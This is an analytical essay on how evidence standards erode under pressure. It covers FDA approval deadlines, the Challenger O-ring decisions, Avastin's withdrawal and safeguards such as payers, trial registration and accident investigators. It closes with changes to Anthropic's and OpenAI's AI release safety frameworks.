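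In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had to leave the market for safety reasons or got a "black box", the agency's most serious warning. The figure for drugs approved at other times was 3%.

The FDA could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug center, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, who ran the center, said the "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready", CTV News reported. Carpenter rechecked the data, admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, and said the FDA had missed many too. The corrected figures were 15% of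 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change the result substantially. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently. Only 28% of the drugs in the corrected study were approved near a deadline, far below Throckmorton's "vast majority".

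Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the work on a larger sample and found that deadlines changed when the FDA acted. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before 1992. Among 337 new drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had, compared with the rest, 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

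Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before deadlines existed, and the link remained. But the FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. Once they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

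*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, when no law requires a decision. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, more than twice the average monthly share. Drugs approved during these surges had more reports of hospitalizations and deaths. Cohen and colleagues attribute the surges to officials' wish to finish pending work, which would exist without any industry money.

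Deadlines probably cause modest harm. Even if the corrected 2008 figures are right and the deadline caused the whole gap, the deadline led to about nine drugs with severe problems in thirteen years. Patients also got hundreds of other drugs sooner.

The fee law expires every five years and was last reauthorized through September 30, 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. A lapse would cut off money for reviewers, so the FDA has a strong reason to reach terms that companies will support. It has already negotiated a draft agreement for 2028 to 2032. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA sends too many rejection letters for drugs it later approves, and it supports new meetings to settle manufacturing problems before they cause a rejection. The draft would also give priority to reviewing the designs of pivotal trials, so not everything industry wants would weaken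 the evidence.

### Reputation and capture

Deadlines push officials to act, but fear of blame can hold them back. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, has described a supervisor who did not want to approve genetically engineered human insulin after a short review. If something went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly", according to *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*. Miller also cites the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which temporarily paralyzed a small number of people and for which officials were publicly punished. Officials are seldom punished this way for delays unless patients organize, as people with AIDS did.

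Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models an agency that guards its reputation for protecting the public. The agency watches harm accumulate in trials according to X(t) = µt + σz(t), where µ is the drug's true danger, t is time, z(t) is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. Harm from a dangerous drug grows in proportion to time, while the noise typically grows only with the square root of time, so the danger becomes clearer the longer the agency waits. The agency learns less from each extra month than from the one before.

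An approval is hard to reverse, so the agency waits until the benefit of approving outweighs both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of learning more. Organized patients make delay more damaging to the agency, so it can be slow with a drug for a neglected disease and quick with one for a disease whose patients protest at its headquarters.

The main rival explanation is capture, the theory that an industry comes to control its regulator. The economist George Stigler argued that companies seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. This version explains erosion poorly because it predicts strict requirements, which large companies can meet more easily than small ones can. A large company can better afford two pivotal trials, for example. Moss and Carpenter use the term "corrosive capture" for industry pressure to reduce regulation, which they think is now probably more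 common.

| Situation | If the agency guards its reputation | If industry has captured the agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large, familiar company applies | Quick approval, because the agency knows the company | Quick approval, because the company has influence |
| Patients are organized but the company is weak | Quick approval | No special treatment |
| A powerful company wants early approval while the public is watching for harm | Caution | Early approval |
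| A drug already on sale proves useless | Slow withdrawal, because it would expose a mistake | Slow withdrawal, because the company objects |

Two of the four rows give the same outcome, so quick approvals for large companies or slow withdrawals do not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often claim capture without ruling out other explanations. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the railroads' new regulator, because it would come to see things the railroads' way. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Olney was only making a prediction.

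The COVID-19 vaccine case fits the reputation theory better, since the FDA kept its two-month rule for fear of losing the public's trust. Industry had not directed the agency's leaders when they sidelined strict reviewers in the early 1970s, although it looked like capture. The 737 MAX case is closer to capture, since Boeing's own employees did much of the checking.

Concern for its reputation can also stop an agency from correcting itself. *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (Carpenter, 2006) pointed out that the FDA office that approved a drug also had legal authority over it afterward. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the Senate in 2004 that the division that approved a drug "regards it as its own child". The agency also lost most of its leverage once a drug was on sale. By September 2004, companies had not started 68% of the 1,191 follow-up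 studies they had promised.

Carpenter blamed the lack of any penalty short of taking the drug off the market. Congress has since given the FDA more choices. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review in Issues in Science and Technology of Carpenter's later book on the FDA, notes that the agency can now require trials after launch as a condition of approval.

### The space shuttle Challenger

An agency can also lower a standard without realizing it. Carpenter and Ting compare drug regulators with space agencies, which can launch a rocket that will fail or ground one that would have flown safely. The best-known study of how the first kind of mistake develops is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

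The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Under the original design, hot gas was never supposed to reach the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, ran tests and found that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so they concluded that the damage was within a safety margin. When they found similar damage after later flights, they treated it as expected.

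In 1985 gas burned through a primary O-ring in a different joint and damaged the backup. A NASA manager then imposed a formal constraint on launches, and waived it for each flight that followed. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned company managers in July that the problem could cost lives. Meanwhile, NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year by 1990.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, with temperatures forecast to fall far below freezing, Thiokol's engineers held a conference call with NASA. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous flight, because cold makes rubber O-rings stiff and slow to seal. But their charts also showed a damaged O-ring from a flight at 75°F. A NASA manager said the data did not prove that cold was to blame, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

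Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and then four managers, without the engineers, voted to launch. Boisjoly later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that the booster was ready, but that night the engineers had to prove that it would fail.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented, because their charts left out the flights with no damage. Of the 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, gas had damaged the rings in these joints on all 4 launched below 65°F and on only 3 of the 19 launched at warmer temperatures. In 1989, statisticians who analyzed the data estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

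After years of work on the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people who followed the rules had redefined each new piece of damage as an acceptable risk, and that each acceptance became the baseline for the next. She called this the "normalization of deviance" and rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to the schedule. Every safe return seemed to confirm that the risk was acceptable. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next.

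Critics think Vaughan blamed the managers too little. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the launch decision was an exercise of power, in which managers overrode engineers who understood the danger. The conference call supports this criticism, since the engineers objected and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. Vaughan's account is much more convincing about the four years before the call, when the same engineers agreed that damaged rings were acceptable.

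The idea is also easy to apply in hindsight. Organizations tolerate many small faults that never cause an accident, and those faults get little attention. To show before a disaster that a tolerated fault is dangerous, someone has to compare cases with and without it, which nobody did with the O-rings.

### Avastin for breast cancer

Withdrawing a product creates opponents who did not exist before people used it. Genentech's Avastin, which slows the growth of blood vessels that feed tumors, was already on sale for other cancers when the company sought approval for advanced breast cancer. In a trial of 722 patients, the time before the cancer grew was about six months with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel alone and more than eleven months when Avastin was added, but Avastin did not significantly extend patients' lives. The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but in February 2008 the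 agency granted accelerated approval.

In two further trials that paired Avastin with several chemotherapy drugs, it delayed the cancer's growth by about one to three months, but patients again lived no longer. Avastin also caused severe high blood pressure, bleeding and, in some patients, heart failure or holes in the stomach or intestines. In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to remove breast cancer from the drug's approved uses, and in December the FDA proposed doing so.

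Genentech demanded a hearing, which was held over two days in June 2011. The company argued that Avastin worked best with paclitaxel and offered to run another trial if the approval could stand in the meantime. Women who had lived for years on the drug pleaded with the panel to keep the approval. Their survival was weak evidence that Avastin worked, because some patients with advanced breast cancer live for years without it, and the panel could not hear from women who had died while taking it. Some patient advocates disagreed with these women, including the National Breast Cancer Coalition, which supported the FDA.

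The panel voted 6 to 0 against the drug on every question. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the approval on November 18, 2011, sixteen months after the advisers' earlier vote. Doctors could still prescribe Avastin for breast cancer because it remained on sale for other cancers, and Medicare did not immediately stop paying for it. European regulators kept the approval for use with paclitaxel. Genentech was partly right about that combination, since a later trial found that it delayed the growth of the cancer by about two months, less than half the gain in the original study.

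The FDA enforced the condition it had attached to Avastin's approval, but withdrawing that approval took two panels and a ruling from the head of the agency. Refusing it in 2008 would have taken only a letter. Makena's owner later resisted withdrawal for even longer.

### The usual sequence and its exceptions

These causes suggest a typical sequence. Under deadline pressure, officials accept slightly less evidence than usual, for a reason that seems sound in that case. No disaster follows, either because serious harm is rare or because nobody is collecting the data that would reveal it, and the exception becomes a precedent. Companies and users come to depend on the looser practice. The officials who could tighten it are often the ones who allowed it, and they act only after the public sees harm.

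Several cases do not fit these explanations. The FDA kept its standard for COVID-19 vaccines despite pressure to have one before a presidential election. Its 2026 policy on wearable blood pressure monitors was a sudden reversal rather than a gradual change through precedents.

Standards have also recovered without a new disaster. One example is the FDA's withdrawal of unconfirmed cancer uses since 2020. Its review of older drugs after 1962 is a partial example, because it followed the thalidomide disaster but removed drugs for being ineffective. The agency prevailed even though those drugs had makers and loyal users. A former FDA employee, writing in Asterisk, describes the decades after 1962 as the height of the agency's influence, when it was among the most admired public organizations in the world. If so, a strong reputation can help an agency correct old mistakes, though it can also tempt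 the agency to hide them.

Even when standards recover, they may fall again. After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joints with a third O-ring and heaters. But foam insulation kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and striking the spacecraft. The design rules did not allow this, yet engineers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing seven more astronauts.

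## What has kept evidence standards up under pressure?

After the Challenger accident, NASA continued to judge for itself which faults were acceptable, and it misjudged the foam before the Columbia accident as it had misjudged the O-rings before Challenger. Most safeguards that have kept standards up elsewhere take some of that judgment away from the organization under pressure, either by giving it to someone else, such as an insurer or an accident investigator, or by fixing a date or a threshold before the pressure starts.

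### Payers as a second gate

In many countries, after a regulator approves a drug, a public insurer or health service decides how much to pay for it, if anything. A drug can win approval by beating a placebo, but the payer can ask the harder question of whether it beats the treatment patients already get. Payers also save money by being strict, as Medicare did when it restricted coverage of Aduhelm.

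Germany has put most new drugs through such a check since 2011. When a company launches a drug, it sends its evidence to the Federal Joint Committee, the main decision-making body in German health care. The committee names the current standard treatment, and a research institute called IQWiG assesses whether the new drug does more for patients. The committee then rates the added benefit as major, considerable, minor or "non-quantifiable", or it finds that the company has not proved any. It can also rate the drug as worse than the existing treatment. The committee sometimes overrules the institute, according to *Shaping a suitable EU HTA dossier template*.

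The rating takes six months, and the company and the insurers then negotiate a price for up to six more. If they can't agree, an arbitration board decides, as *Advancing early access policies for innovative cancer drugs* explains. The company sets its own price at first, for a period that a 2022 law cut from a year to six months.

The committee has usually given low ratings to drugs whose trials had no comparison group. *Joint Clinical Assessment in the EU HTA Regulation* counts 123 German assessments of such drugs. In 79 of them (64%), the committee found no proof of added benefit, and in 37 (30%) it found a benefit it could not quantify. These ratings do not take a drug off the market, but they weaken the company's case for a high price.

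The German check is weakest for rare diseases, where the evidence is often thinnest. The law treats a rare-disease drug's added benefit as established once the EU approves the drug, so the committee cannot rule the benefit unproven. If the committee can't tell how large the benefit is, it must give a rating of "non-quantifiable", according to *Results of health technology assessments of orphan drugs in Germany*. Some of the 37 favorable ratings may therefore reflect this exemption rather than the evidence.

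A strict payer may also lead companies to launch their drugs later. Gandjour (2023), in *Impact of the introduction of the AMNOG law on launch delays*, discusses a study that ranked 30 countries by how soon companies launched new drugs there. Germany ranked near the top, at 3.79, before the AMNOG law and slipped only slightly after it.

Politicians can bypass a payer's review of new drugs, as they did in England. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether the National Health Service should pay for a drug. In 2010 the government created the Cancer Drugs Fund, which paid for expensive cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet reviewed. *Scoping Review of International Experience of a Dedicated Fund* reports that the fund started with a budget of $256 million a year and was spending $598 million by 2015/16.

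In July 2016 the government stopped cancer drugs from bypassing NICE, which now appraises every new one. If a drug looks promising but the evidence is too uncertain, the Cancer Drugs Fund can pay for it for a limited time, often about two years, while researchers collect more data. NICE then decides again. Paul, Wakefield and colleagues (2025), in *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability*, sort these uncertainties into nine kinds, including missing survival data, a lack of relevant comparators and uncertain costs.

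This arrangement gives patients early access and the payer a fixed point at which it can refuse. But it is expensive to run, and *An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience* reports concern about whether the data are good enough. Data from ordinary care often lack a comparison group, so two more years of them may not resolve NICE's original doubt.

### Permissions that expire

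American accelerated approval lasts until someone ends it, as the slow withdrawal of Makena showed. According to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, the European Union's version, the conditional marketing authorization, lasts one year, so on paper a drug leaves the market unless the EU renews its authorization. The EU can do so each year until the company supplies the evidence it promised.

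The EU nearly always renews conditional authorizations. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) followed all 26 cancer drugs that received one in that period. Of their 28 pivotal studies, 26 had no comparison group, and the median study measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients. By March 2025, ten of the drugs had moved to standard authorization, two had left the market and 14 were still conditional. The median time to a final outcome was about four and a half years.

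One of the two withdrawals came at the company's request. The other, of the myeloma drug Blenrep, came after the EU's regulators recommended against renewing it. The EU ended its authorization in December 2023, ten months after the drug lost its American approval, so the annual renewal did not remove it any faster than the American system did.

Long deadlines explain why most of the 14 remaining drugs were still conditional. Ten had not yet reached the due date for their last promised study, and for nine of the 26 drugs that date was more than five years after authorization. The other four of the 14 had passed the date. One of them, the breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan, was three years overdue, but European guidelines give it their highest grade for that use, so a missed deadline does not prove that a drug is bad.

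The EU has withdrawn 8% of its conditional cancer drugs, while the FDA withdrew 22% of its older accelerated approvals. The European drugs have had less time to fail, so the gap may narrow.

Yearly renewals kept ataluren, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, authorized in the EU for more than ten years without conclusive evidence that it worked. Its authorization was conditional, but later trials did not provide the missing evidence. In 2023 it was still on sale at more than €200,000 a year per patient, according to *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence*. The European Commission declined to renew the authorization in March 2025. Germany's provisional listing of health apps has worked better because the law limits it to 24 months.

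The United States sets no expiry date when it orders follow-up studies of drugs with regular approval. Companies completed the promised studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had them, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026). But Hilzenrath's *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026) reports that many such studies of drugs and devices are behind schedule or overdue. Both can be true if companies usually finish, but late. An expiry date would mainly help reduce delays.

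### Compulsory registration of trials

A company that runs five trials and publishes only the two that succeeded makes its drug look better than it is. It can do the same within a single trial by measuring many outcomes and reporting only the one that improved. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of seeming to work on any one outcome, a trial with ten unrelated outcomes has a 22% chance of at least one apparent success.

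Registration makes both tricks harder, because researchers must enter the trial and its main outcome in a public database before they know the results. The American database, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2005 leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication. A 2007 law required companies and researchers to register most trials of FDA-regulated products beyond the earliest phase and to post the results of many of them.

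Researchers had either not published 80% to 90% of the negative or unclear trials of drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis, or had written them up as positive. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials*, compared 142 trials of 37 new psychiatric and neurological drugs from before and after the 2007 law. Before the law, companies registered 64% of the trials and posted results for 10%. Afterward, they did both for all 41 trials. Positive trials had been about one and a half times as likely as the others to be published in a journal, but that gap disappeared after the law.

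These trials were an easy test for the law. Each supported a drug that the FDA went on to approve, so the agency already had the results and the company had a strong incentive to stay on good terms with it.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, found a larger change in 55 large heart trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered before publication, only two did. Twelve of those 25 showed a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so nearly half might have looked like successes if researchers had still been free to choose which outcome to emphasize after seeing the results.

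Registration probably cannot explain the whole drop. By Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, when the database did not yet exist. Registration could still have stopped those researchers from switching outcomes at the end of a trial, but it came too late to improve their original choice of outcomes. The treatments in the later trials may also have been less likely to work.

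Compliance is much poorer outside the trials that support approvals. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under the American law. Researchers had reported results for 41% within the one-year deadline and for 64% overall. Companies complied more often than universities and hospitals. DeVito and colleagues blamed weak enforcement.

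The FDA has since begun to push harder. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and FDA analysts estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results posted. After a reminder, the FDA can send a formal notice of noncompliance and then impose a fine. By mid-2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight notices and no resulting fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more notices in October.

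Europe's record suggests that publicity can partly substitute for fines in getting trial results reported. On the EU's older register, the share of trials with results rose from 50% in 2018 to 84%, according to *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*. During those years, anyone could look up compliance on a public website, the EU Trials Tracker.

Compliance was low again after the EU moved to a new register. Of the first 234 trials due to report there, 116 did so on time, 20 were late and 98 posted no real results, according to Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Bruckner's team also found 47 "results" documents that left out the number of participants, some of the main outcomes, or both. Regulators had not checked their contents.

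The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) calls monitoring a responsibility that the agency shares with the European Commission and the member states. EMA runs the database, while national regulators supervise the trials and can impose penalties. The regulators have promised reminders, better monitoring and, by the end of 2026, public counts of how many trials have posted results, but nobody has yet promised fines.

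### Independent accident investigators

David Graham complained that the FDA division that approved a drug also judged the evidence against it. American aviation separates the two jobs. When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the cause and recommends changes. In the 1970s, Congress made the board fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, so that the board could criticize the FAA. The board doesn't write safety rules, so it has none of its own to defend. Lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits over a crash, which gives companies less reason to fight them.

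The US National Transportation Safety Board can examine the evidence used to approve an aircraft part as well as the part's failure. In September 2019, while the 737 MAX was grounded, it told the FAA that Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to a failure of the MCAS flight-control software did not match what the pilots in the two crashes had faced. It urged the agency to check whether other aircraft relied on similar assumptions. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the board publicly reported about a month later that the bolts meant to secure the panel were missing.

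The National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend safety changes. In July 1996 a fuel tank exploded on TWA flight 800, killing all 230 people aboard. That December the board urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to reduce flammable vapor in fuel tanks. The FAA did not require this until 2008, partly because of the cost. The board also could not have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash.

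Investigators also need to know that something has gone wrong. A plane crash is obvious, but a drug that slightly raises the risk of a heart attack, or does nothing at all, produces no single event that reveals the problem. Surgeons replaced failed ASR hips one patient at a time, and the pattern became visible only because national registries counted the replacements. A medical equivalent of the NTSB would need such counts before it could investigate problems like these.

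### Regulators checking one another

A company that wants to sell a drug worldwide must satisfy several regulators, and one can catch what another missed. Frances Kelsey, at the US Food and Drug Administration, was still holding up approval of thalidomide when it was already on sale across Europe. But a later regulator can also repeat an earlier one's mistake if it takes the earlier approval as evidence that the drug is good.

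In *FDA first to global follow-on*, Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026) examined 36 uses of new cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated pathway from 2019 to 2023, before any other regulator had acted. By January 2025 the EU had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. Some companies had not applied and some reviews were unfinished, so a missing approval is not necessarily a rejection.

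The EU relied on the same pivotal trials as the FDA for 24 of its 28 approvals, and almost always on the same main measurement, usually the share of patients whose tumors shrank. The main difference was that in 21 of those 24 cases the EU used a different cut-off date for the data, typically several months later, so it could see more of how long the responses lasted. This improved the evidence, but it did not make up for the lack of a comparison group in trials that had none. The EU was not always the more cautious regulator, since in 11 cases it based its decision on a broader group of patients.

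EU reviews of these drugs took a median of 419 days, including time spent waiting for answers from companies, compared with 214 days at the FDA. Patients in Europe therefore waited more than half a year longer, both for drugs that worked and for drugs that did not.

Australia followed the FDA most closely. Its regulator can rely on the reviews of trusted foreign regulators, and in five of the 18 approvals that Kim and colleagues could compare, it matched the FDA on the type of approval, the trials, the patients, the measurement and the cut-off date. Companies applied there a median of about a year after they applied to the FDA. Relying on foreign reviews saves a smaller agency a lot of work, but if the FDA made a mistake in one of those five cases, Australia probably repeated it.

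Japan gave ordinary approval to 14 of its 15 drugs, ten of them on the same trials that the FDA had accepted only provisionally. Its regulator often looked separately at Japanese patients, and its conditional pathway is open to few drugs. Still, a later regulator can require less evidence than the first one did, at least on paper.

Other regulators have not simply adopted the FDA's practices. From 2018 to 2022, the FDA used at least one special route, such as faster review or provisional approval, for 75% of new drugs, while the European agency did so for 36%, according to *Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment*.

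Kim and colleagues want regulators to align their standards and review drugs together, which would bring good drugs to more countries sooner but leave fewer independent reviews of the same data. If regulators share the work of checking files but each makes its own decision, they could keep some of the speed and some of the independent review.

### The safeguards side by side

Three more safeguards from earlier cases are the thresholds the FDA published before it saw any COVID-19 vaccine results, the rule that a confirmatory trial should be under way before accelerated approval, and shared platform trials such as RECOVERY.

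The table compares cases. Nobody has tested one of these safeguards by introducing it in some randomly chosen fields and not in others. The best cases also had other advantages. The COVID-19 vaccines, for example, passed their thresholds easily.

| Safeguard | Best case | Worst case | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payer as a second gate | Medicare paid for Aduhelm only in randomized trials | England's first Cancer Drugs Fund paid for drugs that NICE had rejected | A payer that covers most patients and that politicians do not bypass |
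| Permission that expires | Germany removed 16 of 50 provisional apps | The EU renewed ataluren for more than ten years | A final date that officials and courts enforce |
| Compulsory trial registration | Companies posted results for all 41 later trials behind new neuropsychiatric drugs | Sponsors of 98 of 234 trials on the new EU register posted no real results | Someone who reads the entries, and penalties that regulators use |
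| Independent investigator | The NTSB challenged the assumptions behind the 737 MAX | The FAA took more than 11 years to act on fuel tanks | Visible accidents and a regulator that responds |
| Second regulator | The FDA held back thalidomide while Europe sold it | Australia matched the FDA on every point in 5 of 18 approvals | Its own examination of the evidence |
| Threshold published in advance | The FDA kept its two-month rule for COVID-19 vaccines | NASA set a formal limit on launches after O-ring damage, then waived it for every flight | A public record of who waives it |
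| Confirmatory trial begun before approval | The Leqembi trial settled the drug's status within six months | The Elevidys trial missed its main goal and the FDA granted full approval anyway | A regulator willing to act on a bad result |
| Shared platform trial | RECOVERY showed in 89 days that dexamethasone saves lives | RECOVERY's plasma result came after the FDA had authorized plasma | Many hospitals, simple forms and an outcome that is hard to misjudge |

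One safeguard can make up for another's failure, as when Medicare restricted coverage of Aduhelm after the FDA approved it. This works only if the same pressure doesn't weaken both. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues followed 26 cancer drugs that the EU had conditionally authorized. Spain's health system agreed to pay for 22 of them, a median of 2.4 years after authorization and about two years before the typical drug's conditional status was settled. Of the 18 drugs scored on a standard European scale of clinical benefit, only three offered a substantial benefit.

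## How has the evidence AI companies require before release changed?

Unlike drug makers, the companies that build frontier models wrote their own evidence requirements. Some laws now make them publish a safety framework, but each company still decides most of what its framework requires and can rewrite it. The best-documented changes are at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

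### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, if a model gained a dangerous ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. Level 3 combines filters that block requests about such weapons with protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

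Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund interpret this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

A footnote to the promise contained an exception, which Anthropic later widened. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many people outside the company still thought the promise was binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

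Anthropic also extended the interval between its tests from three months to six. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), it did so after finishing a round of evaluations three days late in 2024. It argued that rushed testers do a poor job of drawing out what a model can do. That is a fair reason, and Anthropic itself disclosed both that it had missed the deadline and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step.

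Anthropic's May 2025 change is harder to defend. The Level 3 security standard had excluded from the threats it covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It called this a minor revision, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied it to a model.

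### The 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the language that implied a pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic's own list and the industry list are similar for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet both. The lists differ much more for models that could automate AI research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that not even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list consists of research projects on security, central records of AI development, better testing and public reports. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic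 writes that it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The 2024 exception already let the company loosen its safeguards in response to a rival's actions, so the rewrite mainly freed it from its promise before that happened.

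The second reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Any rule that makes a company report on itself has this flaw. Removing those consequences makes an honest report more likely, but it also means that less happens when a report shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

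Anthropic replaced the promise with new forms of disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover unreleased models if they pose significant extra risks. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report must state how large the overall risk is and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. One was to be better at finding ways around its own biological weapons filters than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though the company did the comparison itself.

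The requirement for outside review is narrower. Version 3.0 required it only if a model could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request a review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is hardly an outside check. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026).

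Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report that discloses a high risk and justifies the release will cause much less scandal than breaking a promise to pause would have. They also warn that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the new disclosures, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

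In the policy's favor, Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. It could have kept its promise to pause and used the exception, but then it would have had a reason to argue that each release added little risk. They conclude that openly dropping a promise is better than keeping one the company won't honor. Their argument is persuasive about the promise as Anthropic wrote it, but weaker as a defense of what replaced it, since they list firmer commitments that would have been a small burden, such as requiring the board to approve the release of the most capable models.

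### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI rates its models against two thresholds, High and Critical, for help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Before April 2025 it would not release a model that it rated above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it can release a High model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The earlier rating also took safeguards into account, so the change was smaller than it sounds. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

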